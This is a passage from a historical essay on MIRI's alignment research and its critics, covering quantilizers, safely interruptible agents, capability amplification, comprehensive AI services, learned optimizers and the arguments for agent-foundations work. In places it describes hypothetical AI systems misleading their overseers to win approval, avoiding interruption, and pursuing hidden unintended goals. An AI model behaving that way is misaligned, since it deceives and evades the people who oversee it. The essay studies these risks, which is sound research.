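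Christiano later grouped this design with an AI that imitates what its user would tell it to do and an AI that learns what its user would prefer it to do in the short term. He called all three "act-based", a name he credited to Yudkowsky. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), he suggested that the approach might avoid the questions about rational agency on MIRI's agenda. Designers wouldn't have to define what it means to pursue a goal rationally before building a system that did what its user approved of.

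Critics wondered whether the difference would last. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several of their doubts, including that picking the most approved action is still maximizing a score. If Arthur searches hard enough, it may find an action whose description misleads Hugh into rating it highly. Christiano answered that Hugh's approval could also govern the steps of Arthur's thinking, so that Arthur would not search for such actions unless Hugh approved of the search. The skeptics replied that he hadn't described the mathematics that would replace maximization.

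Soares had a different worry, about systems that predict people. His MIRI colleague Jessica Taylor described it in an online exchange without fully endorsing it. A mathematician answering a hard question breaks it into parts and decides which are worth pursuing, and a machine that has to predict the mathematician's answer probably has to do something similar. That would make the machine a capable planner, though nobody designed its planning or understands it. If it plans well but is poor at working out what the mathematician wants, it may produce an excellent plan for the wrong purpose.

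This is an early form of the worry about hidden optimizers inside learned systems. It comes from what prediction requires, and would apply even to a planner with inconsistent preferences. Christiano accepted much of it, but not the conclusion that researchers must first solve decision theory. Under many decision theories, an agent would choose to keep the theory it has, so an independent agent that started with a bad one might never change it. An agent that defers to people could start with a bad theory and let them correct it.

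### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a different way to limit maximization in 2015. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

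Take q to be 10%. Before the ranking, an action a has some probability p(a). Discarding nine-tenths of the distribution can multiply the probability of any remaining action by at most ten. So for any kind of harm that can't be negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

which is ten times the trusted level when q is 0.1. If a person in that position would cause a disaster once in a million tries, the quantilizer will cause one at most once in 100,000. The designers don't have to say what counts as a disaster, or even think of it. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing with the same guarantee for every possible harm has a higher expected utility.

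The guarantee weakens as the task gets harder. For a feat that only one human attempt in a million would achieve, designers would need to set q to about one in a million, which raises the bound on harm to a million times the trusted level. The bound rises by the same amount if the quantilizer makes a fresh choice from the top 10% at each of six steps, because each step multiplies it by ten. A quantilizer can therefore safely be somewhat better than the people it starts from, but not enormously better, which puts it at a disadvantage against any competitor willing to maximize.

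By design, a quantilizer often passes over actions that its own utility function scores higher than the one it takes. An observer who knew the function could name a higher-scoring action, so the quantilizer would not be efficient by Yudkowsky's definition. Taylor accepted the lower score because the utility function might be wrong, in which case its highest-scoring action might be the most dangerous one.

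Such a machine might not stay limited. Armstrong had argued in 2011 that a "satisficer", an agent that accepts any plan with a good enough result, might accept a plan to turn itself into a maximizer, since that would surely give a good enough result. A quantilizer has some protection if people in the trusted distribution hardly ever build maximizers, because it will build them at most ten times as often as they do. Armstrong's objection requires only that nothing in the machine's standard for a plan counts against building a maximizer, so it doesn't depend on the machine losing money in circular trades.

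### Interrupting a learner

Orseau and Armstrong presented their work on safely interruptible agents in 2016. Armstrong was affiliated with both MIRI and an Oxford institute. The two researchers imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outdoors and brings it in, but doesn't want it to learn from this to avoid going out.

Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose that fetching a box earns 10 points and sorting earns 6, and that people interrupt half of the trips, which then earn nothing. An algorithm called Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forces that action. It values a trip outside at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot stays in. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if a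 person forces a different one, so it values the trip at 10 points and the robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in the long run, as long as the interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Sarsa needs a small change so that it updates on the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

Both methods aim at high expected reward, so describing the robot by a utility function, as Yudkowsky's Stanford talk had recommended, would not have revealed the difference between them. The result is limited, though. The Q-learner ignores interruptions because it learns as though they will never happen again, which is false. The proof does not cover a machine that understands its operators and makes plans about them, and the robot has no reason to keep its off-switch working, as in the shutdown problem.

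### Half of MIRI's research time

In July 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda in *New paper* (2016) and said it planned to spend about half of its research time on it. The first agenda was neutral about how people would build advanced AI, while the second covered the case where advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends from the machine learning of the day. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets out the second agenda and lists eight problems.

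The first three concern act-based agents: noticing when training data leave a question open, imitating people doing difficult tasks, and helping a human overseer judge a system's work. Another is "mild optimization", or stopping once a goal has been achieved fairly well, which quantilizers address. The rest are defining goals in terms of the world instead of sensory data, forming cautious concepts, keeping side effects small, and removing a system's incentives to deceive people or gather resources.

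Muehlhauser and Helm had used the legend of the tank-spotting network to argue for explicit goals, but Taylor and colleagues drew a lesson about training from it. A better classifier would detect that its training pictures showed each army's tanks in only one kind of weather, and would flag a picture of a missing combination for a person to label. Methods for choosing which examples to have labeled already existed, but they relied on assumptions that seemed much too strong for a system acting in the world. For example, some assumed that later cases would resemble the training examples, which stops being true once an enemy learns about the classifier and repaints its tanks.

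Taylor and colleagues held these proposals to the same high standard as MIRI's other work. They wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and solutions that would still hold for systems far more capable than any that existed then. They expected no single idea to meet that standard. MIRI judged that having an AI ask about unclear cases was probably too mild a restriction by itself, and that strict imitation of humans probably couldn't be made efficient. They hoped to combine several partial measures.

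When MIRI took questions from the public in October 2016, one person asked why it was moving into machine learning if its purpose was to do neglected research (MIRI, 2016). Taylor answered that these particular problems were neglected too, and that if advanced AI came soon, there would be less time for anyone to work on them. Taylor also found it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how feedback might train a learning system to do good things. Another staff member said that, after two new hires on agent foundations, the next couple would ideally work on machine learning.

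The agenda lasted about a year. In July 2017 MIRI announced that it would put relatively little work into it over the following twelve months, because Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire were leaving and Andrew Critch was on leave. Those three had written the paper with Yudkowsky. The stated reason was staffing rather than a discovery that the approach was mistaken. At the 2016 session, Soares had similarly described the original split as the natural result of hiring people with their own views, rather than a change of strategy. But an organization that considered the work essential could have hired replacements. MIRI's commitment to this agenda seems to have depended on a few people, unlike its commitment to agent foundations.

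### Prosaic alignment and amplification

In 2016, Christiano argued that alignment research should start from existing methods. He thought people might build AI as capable as themselves by scaling up techniques much like those already in use, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI and wanted researchers to try to align it first, because they could study it concretely and their work would matter most if advanced AI came soon. If new techniques appeared later, researchers could deal with the extra difficulties then. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky expected the new techniques to bring the worst difficulties, and also doubted that anyone could align systems of the current kind.

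When MIRI took those questions, Soares said he disagreed with Christiano about how hard alignment would be without a correct, principled theory of how a system does its abstract reasoning. That was a different reason to work on agent foundations from the claim that every capable system becomes a maximizer.

Christiano's main proposal for prosaic AI was capability amplification. It starts with a person, H, and a weak AI assistant, A₀. Given a hard question, H breaks it into easier ones, hands these to many copies of A₀, and assembles the answers. This team can do more than H or A₀ alone, but it is slow. Engineers then train a faster system, A₁, to do what the team does, and H works with copies of A₁ on harder questions still. In general,

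Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

where "Amplify" forms the team and "Distil" trains its faster replacement. The hope is that each system is only a little more capable than the overseers who check it, and that good behaviour carries over from each round to the next.

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote out his objections, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky's first objection was about combining many limited workers. He asked how assistants who each worked for a single day, and could learn only as far as algebra in that time, could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. If they managed it by following instructions that none of them understood, their good intentions would not affect the result. Christiano replied that bad behaviour is caused by processes that search for harmful outcomes. He hoped to start with agents that contained no such process and combine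 them without creating one, and he suggested settling the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks.

Christiano had compared amplification to AlphaGo, in which a search through possible moves improves on a network's first guesses and the network then learns from the search. Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the important part, which is that the rules of Go determine who won. This keeps the system aimed at winning through any number of training rounds, whereas an amplified team has only its own opinion of whether it is improving.

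Yudkowsky also described the "X-and-only-X" problem. An engineer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out secret phone signals. Training on the first test rewards any program that solves the cube, including one that sends the signals. Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem entirely, because the copy would have only the properties the person had. This was one reason he found Christiano's work exciting.

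That concession suggests that Yudkowsky did not require an AI to have coherent preferences before he would trust it. An exact copy of a person would have the person's inconsistent preferences, and he was prepared to trust copies of some people he knew. He doubted that anyone could make such a copy. Imitating something is harder than outperforming it. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate a person perfectly might have to be superhuman already, and its makers would need some way to trust it before the process began.

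Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible but said he didn't rely on it. He hoped that a somewhat smarter overseer with access to a system's internal workings could detect hidden side effects. He and Yudkowsky agreed more closely about competition. Yudkowsky had understood one version of the plan to need a million AIs checking one another. Christiano accepted that a million-fold slowdown would be fatal and thought even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would be, but he had other techniques in mind.

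Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned powerful AI unless its makers already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, and added that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would align such an AI either. Christiano answered that most of the difficulties would also arise in a design based on agent foundations. He could imagine agent foundations research solving them mainly if people planned to do without large-scale machine learning, and he considered doing without it a very serious handicap.

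### Comprehensive AI Services

In January 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or criticizing a plan. One of these services is developing new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself the way Omohundro's chess robot did. Engineers and their automated tools would improve the components, much as they do now.

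Drexler devoted a chapter to arguing that such a collection isn't equivalent to a utility-maximizing agent, even if every service in it is rational. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents, and rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Treating the services as one agent would also hide conflicts between them that a user may want. For example, one service can propose a plan while a rival looks for its faults, and the user can consult either of them.

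This answers one use of the coherence argument, since the theorems constrain a single set of preferences and don't show that a group will have one. Bales's example of a company board with circular majority votes illustrates the same point. The argument might apply again if competition rewarded groups that acted as one, but that is an economic claim that needs its own evidence.

The other doubts about tools also apply to services. A company that lets one system plan and act across many tasks may outcompete a company that coordinates dozens of narrow systems. Drexler accepted that people might build such agents, but he expected powerful services to exist by then, and those services could help control the agents.

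A service might also contain an optimizer that nobody intended. In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training selects programs that score well, and on varied tasks such a program may itself search for ways to achieve a goal. Its goal only has to match the intended task on the training examples, so a translation service could have a goal beyond translation even though its designers asked only for accurate text. This argument depends on what training selects for, and the unintended optimizer could be dangerous without satisfying the axioms exactly.

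### What MIRI rejected and what it worked on

Yudkowsky flatly denied that tool AI was an obvious solution that made MIRI's research unnecessary, and that capability amplification, as he understood it in 2018, could work. He did not rule out advisory systems in general or further work on Christiano's ideas.

MIRI researchers worked on quantilizers and other forms of mild optimization, on the problems of imitation and oversight that underlie act-based agents, and, through Armstrong, on interruption. They thought no approach was enough alone, either because it was too weak to compete with a maximizer or because its guarantees failed for very capable systems. Comprehensive AI Services never became part of MIRI's research programme, although the work on learned optimizers is directly relevant to it.

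## 2015 to 2022: The reasons given for the agenda, and how many needed the theorems

Outsiders kept asking MIRI to justify its research agenda, and its researchers explained the case for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) several times between 2015 and 2018, mostly to donors and other people worried about AI. Their explanations are the best evidence of how much the research depended on the coherence argument. Most of the reasons they gave don't need that argument, because they would still persuade somebody who thinks that capable AI may never become a consistent maximizer.

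### Problems that a giant computer would not solve

Soares gave an early and detailed answer in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), when the research team had three members. He wrote that MIRI looked for problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with enormous computing power and a very simple goal. It then filtered these problems with tests like those in the technical agenda, which Soares considered uncontroversial. He also made the controversial claim that solutions to these problems would make AI safer whatever its architecture, and gave four reasons for it.

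One reason was the danger of building powerful systems without understanding them. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the program's solutions did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had wanted a circuit that worked anywhere, and had tested candidates on a simulated board, no amount of testing would have revealed the problem unless they had thought to simulate radio reception. Soares concluded that testing a smarter-than-human system is essential but not enough, and that its designers also need to know how its search for solutions works.

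The evolutionary program had no preferences, so the coherence theorems are irrelevant to this example. The example also gives no reason to study idealized agents rather than machine learning. Someone impressed by it could study the search methods that engineers actually use, and Soares acknowledged that many researchers were already building tools to look inside neural networks.

His next reason did favour the idealized problems. He divided open problems in AI into those that people can solve in principle but not in practice, and those that they can't solve even in principle. Recognizing pictures is in the first group. If an indestructible box displayed pictures, asked questions about them and scored the answers, a version of AIXI with enough computing power could learn to answer very well. (The box has to be indestructible to rule out wireheading.) The same method works for any task with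 a score that arrives from outside. Soares regarded deep learning as an exciting way to make such solutions practical. MIRI would work on problems in the second group. Making diamond, the agenda's example of a goal about the world, was one of these, because nobody could write even a hopelessly slow program to do it reliably.

This is probably the clearest reason MIRI gave for passing over machine learning, and it doesn't involve consistent preferences. Soares called the division imperfect, and it leaves out the important problem that someone who knows the ideal way to earn a score still can't tell from that which goals a real network will learn when people train it to earn one.

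Soares also argued that a solution in principle is useful even if nobody runs it, as Shannon's perfect chess algorithm was. He added that DeepMind's founders had counted Legg's thesis, on the theory of ideal reinforcement learners, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI. Finally, he pointed out that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before there were computers, and that Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. These examples are encouraging, but Soares chose them because they succeeded, and a fair record would also count the attempts at foundations that failed.

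### Five results and twelve reviewers

The agenda had its most thorough outside examination in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a funder whose executive director was Karnofsky, was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year for two years. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. All five were HRAD work. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with programs that reason about computations like their own.

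Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers for these papers. The fifth result, logical induction, existed only as a presentation, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and then the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

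The advisors found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer admired. The advisors generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 instead of the larger sum. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to August 2016.

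The sample of papers wasn't ideal. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid judging anything Christiano had helped write, and no outside reviewer saw the strongest result. MIRI had also predicted a lukewarm reception. For one of the papers, Soares gave an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would call it good and a 57% chance of "meh". Open Philanthropy called its judgment about the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The review is therefore better evidence about the papers than about the reasons for writing them.

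### What Soares said about irrationality

Open Philanthropy published much of the criticism in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), and Soares answered it point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One of his answers is directly relevant to the coherence argument.

An advisor had guessed that MIRI cared about logical uncertainty because it expected self-modifying agents to rewrite themselves until they fitted a formal theory of rationality, so it would be safer to start with agents that already fitted one. This is close to Omohundro's argument. Soares found the scenario relatively plausible but "not high up on my list of concerns". He was more concerned about a similar idea, that any sufficiently advanced AI will have reasons to correct irrationalities in its own thinking. A safety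 measure that relies on the AI staying irrational in some way would have to withstand that pressure. But he said his main reasons for caring about logical uncertainty were that he expected methods people understand in a principled way to be safer, thought some understanding of how an AI does its abstract reasoning was close to indispensable, and found the problem surprisingly tractable.

So the coherence argument has a modest role, as a warning to designers against one kind of safety measure, much as in Yudkowsky's Arbital article. It isn't the main reason given for studying ideal reasoning. This is one researcher's ranking, written for a funder. Four months earlier, Yudkowsky had given the theorems a far more prominent place in the Stanford talk.

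Elsewhere in the comments, Soares did describe AI in terms of maximization. He imagined a function f that takes the AI's next action and returns how good the universe will be as a result, and suggested that the whole problem of AI is to find an action that makes f large. A theory of logical uncertainty would help with the search, and a decision theory would settle what "as a result" means. This describes what designers want, and they can want the best available outcome without a theorem showing that every capable machine will pursue one.

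Soares thought that he and the advisors disagreed mainly about how hard it is to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about how far basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. He had in mind a change as large as the one from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. One advisor had offered double Q-learning as an example of good research, because it corrects ordinary Q-learning's habit of overestimating future rewards. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus efforts, but expected machine learning researchers to do such work without MIRI. He also thought it made little difference to the value of HRAD whether people used AI as an agent or a tool, which suggests that he was not relying on the claim that AI must become an agent.

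In a fundraising post that autumn, MIRI wrote that the designs people could align were a small target in an enormous space. Soares wrote in the post that MIRI focused more on how a system reasons and plans than on its goals. He admitted in a footnote that he hadn't argued for this focus.

### Planning in a part that nobody understands

Taylor made a more explicit argument early the next year, which MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) described as the key motivations for the HRAD research. Taylor distinguished "top-level" reasoning, which a system does in a way its designers understand, from reasoning that arises in its subsystems and that they don't understand by default. In AlphaGo, the search through possible moves and the training procedure are top-level. Whatever the network does internally to judge a position is subsystem reasoning.

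The argument concerns "good consequentialist reasoning", which means predicting the results of actions in a complicated world and planning accordingly, as people do when they carry out a project over several years. It also uses MIRI's term "pivotal act", an action that decisively changes humanity's prospects. It has five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
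2. The default path of AI development won't put this reasoning at the top level.
3. So it will happen in subsystems.
4. Such a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
5. So the first systems this powerful will have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

MIRI hoped HRAD would block the second step. If researchers found a simple core of good reasoning, engineers could build it in at the top level, where they could understand it. The engineers would still have to point it at the right goal.

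The argument is about machine learning and anticipates the later analysis of learned optimizers. It doesn't depend on coherence, because a subsystem with a harmful goal and the ability to plan for years could do great damage even if it had circular preferences about paint colours.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the write-up, doubted the first step most. He thought an early system might perform a pivotal act while reasoning about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves but does not model the physical world. He was also unsure that the goal would be random, since training might push it towards something reasonable. One reply drew on instrumental convergence to argue that training can do little to distinguish between final goals if many of them lead to the same behaviour.

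Soares also corrected Taylor, who had attributed to MIRI the intuition that a small core of good reasoning exists and is important for building capable AI. Soares said his own intuition was that good reasoning has a short description, and that people who know it will be better able to build systems where the reasoning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He expected that people could also build very capable AI without knowing that description, and said he would be less worried if they couldn't. Taylor then asked whether the simple core must at least be present somewhere in any highly capable system. Soares found that pretty plausible for designs within human reach, but wrote "I'm not resting my argument on it".

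In that exchange, Soares declined to rely on a claim closely related to the strong version of the coherence argument, in which a machine gets its power from approximating an ideal of rationality. His case needed only the weaker claim that an understandable way of reasoning exists and that people can find it.

Taylor acknowledged that even if engineers need a theory of good reasoning, nobody had clearly argued that the way to find one was to study decision theory rather than, say, how to train learning systems that plan with a model of the world. Taylor thought the choice was "mostly based on intuitions" that were hard to defend explicitly. AlphaGo's search already handled some uncertainty about the results of long calculations without anyone having a full theory of it, and perhaps later methods would do the same.

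If the theorems influenced the agenda, it was probably through these intuitions. Much of the agenda concerns places where the standard picture of a rational agent, with its probabilities and utilities, breaks down. A researcher who thinks that the theorems make this picture the ideal will naturally see those gaps as fundamental. Someone who began with trained networks would probably have listed different problems. Taylor didn't trace the intuitions to the theorems, though, and there were other reasons to accept the picture, since probability theory was already useful throughout AI.

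### Dewey's 10%

Later in 2017 Dewey published his own assessment. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD, but none of their versions seemed persuasive or true to MIRI's views. He instead gave a basic case, which was that advanced AI will have a huge impact and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. On this argument, designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should first work out what they are doing.

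Dewey pointed out that this case doesn't depend on any specific way AI might fail, or on a link between a failure and an HRAD problem. It doesn't depend on coherence either. But it would support almost any basic science of AI, so most of the disagreement was over whether HRAD was the right one.

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, if it reached maturity and researchers did relatively little other alignment work. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, though AIXI, the obvious candidate, had been available since 2000. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but that is a weaker kind of usefulness. He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported HRAD. He noticed a possible double standard,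 because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory and he still believed it was good philosophy. But a few philosophers who had studied that work closely had convinced him, and nobody had done the same for HRAD.

Dewey's estimate fell to about 10% once he allowed for other research. He was roughly 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea largely from Christiano. If HRAD proved necessary, he thought failures in earlier systems would probably give some warning. He also thought it very likely that parts of his assessment were miscalibrated. Even 10% was enough for him to want some funding for HRAD, since hardly anybody else would do the work.

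Soares replied that the basic case was a decent summary, but he changed its emphasis. He feared design decisions that look small early on and prove very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programmers were still fixing the resulting security holes decades later. He expected most serious flaws in an AI either to keep it from working or to make it obviously misaligned, which are less dramatic outcomes than Dewey's version implied.

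He also objected to the stress on unknown problems, because MIRI had particular failures in mind. A system might steer towards extreme solutions. Its goal might match what people want while it is weak, then diverge as it grows stronger. It might also gain by misleading its programmers. He wrote that if MIRI had expected a very different set of failures, it would have had different research priorities.

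Dewey found this confusing, because Soares's own example was logical uncertainty, which MIRI had not chosen with any concrete failure in mind. In 2016 Soares had written that in most cases MIRI didn't work backwards from imagined disasters. He now explained that work on each HRAD problem should help with many failures at once. The two statements are consistent if the foreseen failures set the general aim and mathematical intuition picked the topics. But then the failures don't explain why logical uncertainty was a better topic than some other gap in people's understanding of AI.

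The coherence argument would also matter here. A machine steers towards extreme solutions only if it optimizes hard for something. If the argument were sound, every sufficiently capable AI would optimize hard. Without it, one has to argue that training, competition or the designers will produce hard optimization, which is quite possible but depends on facts about engineering and economics.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had earlier decided against giving. Its main stated reason was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisors' views still left it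 sceptical of MIRI's research. Under MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, a commenter unimpressed by Open Philanthropy's first review had bet $1,000 on whether the next would be more favourable, and later conceded the bet.

The funder changed its mind because a piece of mathematics impressed its reviewer, not because of any new argument about maximizers. That mathematics owed a good deal to the coherence tradition. The theorems had given MIRI a research tool that was useful even to people who doubted MIRI's forecasts.

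### Puzzles and confusion

In autumn 2018, Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency", first published as a series of posts, recast most of the agenda as a single puzzle. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same material as everything else in it, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but no such theory exists for agents like Emmy.

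Their "five-and-ten problem" shows how strange her position is. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more. To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

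This is a sharper form of the agenda's puzzle about counterfactuals, and like that puzzle it doesn't depend on the axioms of expected utility.

Demski and Garrabrant add a more practical argument, about learning whether to trust a program by watching it. Suppose people want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. They can run a candidate but can't understand its code. Let B(L) be the largest number of 1s that any program of length L prints before its first 0. A tester would have to see more than B(L) 1s in a row to be certain that a program of that length will never print a 0. B(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the testing soon takes impossibly long as L increases.

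This is a worst case, and it assumes that the tester wants certainty. Demski and Garrabrant note that the average wait also grows too fast, but a few extreme programs determine that average, so it is a poor guide to the wait for a typical program. The example still shows why MIRI distrusted testing. Like the oscillator, it is equally a reason to develop tools for inspecting trained networks.

They feared that AI developers would be working with the wrong basic concepts of agency. They didn't expect developers to write systems in formal logic, or a disaster to happen because some system was "bad at counterfactuals". They left aside the long argument over whether AI safety needs these particular insights, and presented the research as an intellectual puzzle rather than an "instrumental strategy". Curiosity is a reason to study the puzzle that doesn't depend on a coherence theorem, but it isn't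 enough to justify giving the puzzle priority over other safety research.

MIRI's leadership used the word "deconfusion" for a similar idea. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, defined it roughly as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 couldn't have explained any better than a child what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", but a student today can learn the concepts that clear it up. Soares thought that people were similarly confused about "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task. Anna Salamon, a board member, said that without the idea of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane".

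Soares saw the confusion as urgent because people can build powerful AI without clear concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Engineers might similarly reach general AI through gradient descent, which trains a neural network by many small corrections, and find that, like humans, it had goals of its own. Soares expected systems built this way to be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress in making them robust. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about neural networks in 2008. The complaint is about how people can understand a machine, not whether the machine's preferences are consistent.

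Deconfusion is hard to check from outside. Soares conceded that for the moment people had to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with few concrete demonstrations. Outsiders have to trust the researchers' sense that they are less confused than before, and Open Philanthropy had been in roughly the same position in 2016.

### Is there a precise theory to find?

In his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", Ngo questioned an assumption behind much of this. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum in physics or fitness in biology. Momentum has an exact definition and obeys simple equations. Fitness is a useful idea, but an organism's fitness depends on so many details of its body and surroundings that no short formula will predict it. Ngo thought that many people around MIRI treated rationality as if it were like momentum, and he was sceptical. He thought this attitude went with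 several other beliefs, including that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are really bad even when they have no clear harmful consequences.

The last of these is the coherence argument without the money pump. Ngo's diagnosis suggests how the theorems could matter even if nobody cites them as a premise. A realist about rationality would hope to find a result like the derivation of one form of ideal choice from four short axioms, and having one would encourage the search for more.

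Demski, at least, rejected the diagnosis. "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world," he wrote. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency, and thought safety work fairly hopeless in that state. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, quote his remark in the most systematic survey of the debate. They read the published and informal literature, consulted people who had taken positions, and found four separate cases for HRAD:

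- Incidental utility: the research does some good for safety. Wei Dai, for example, argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures could fail. This case doesn't claim that HRAD is the best use of anyone's time.
- Deconfusion: people can't align advanced AI until they are less confused about agency. Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and others at MIRI made this case.
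- Precise specification: researchers can find a theory exact enough to build at least one AI from the ground up and know why it is safe. Demski expected this to be possible eventually, without necessarily saying that he was working towards it.
- Prediction: researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do, including one that engineers trained without understanding it. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for this, though John Wentworth, a researcher elsewhere, was pursuing it.

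Part of the dispute is over what "precise" means. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can stack other theories on top of it. In their view, an imprecise theory works like an analogy and supports at most one further step. Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be precise in this sense, and thought that imprecise ones would be too many steps removed from real systems to help much. Ngo made a different objection to the deconfusion case, pointing out that work on machine learning can also remove confusion.

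They also argued that making HRAD the top priority requires believing that AI safety matters, that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and that at least one of the last three cases is right. Every argument for making it the top priority therefore depends on pessimism about machine learning. They don't cite a coherence theorem in any of the four cases.

The prediction case could make the most use of a coherence theorem, because the coherence argument, like the prediction case, is about every sufficiently capable AI, however it is built. If the argument worked, it would supply part of the predictive theory. Otherwise, there has to be some other reason to expect a single theory to cover all these systems. The precise specification case needs much less from the theorems, since designers who want to build one well-understood maximizer don't have to show that other machines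 will become maximizers.

The table sorts the reasons by how much each would lose if the coherence argument failed.

| Reason for the research | Who gave it | Dependence on the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| It is dangerous to build powerful AI without understanding how it reasons | *MIRI's Approach*; Soares; Dewey's basic case | None |
| Researchers should start with problems they couldn't solve even with unlimited computing power | *MIRI's Approach* | None |
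| Theory has prepared the way for practice in other fields | *MIRI's Approach* | None |
| Other researchers will neglect these problems | Soares; MIRI | None |
| Training will put planning in opaque subsystems with unintended goals | Taylor | None; it needs goals and planning, not consistency |
| People are confused about what agency is | Demski and Garrabrant; Soares | None |
| A precise theory would let people build one AI they can trust | Demski, in Rice and Manheim | Slight; the designers can choose to build a maximizer |
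| Decision theory and logical uncertainty are the right topics | Taylor, who called this mostly intuition | Unclear; the theorems may have shaped the intuition |
| Strong optimizers will fail in foreseeable ways | Soares, replying to Dewey | Partial; there are other grounds for expecting strong optimization |
| A precise theory would predict what any AI will do | Wentworth, in Rice and Manheim | Considerable, unless something else shows that one theory fits every design |
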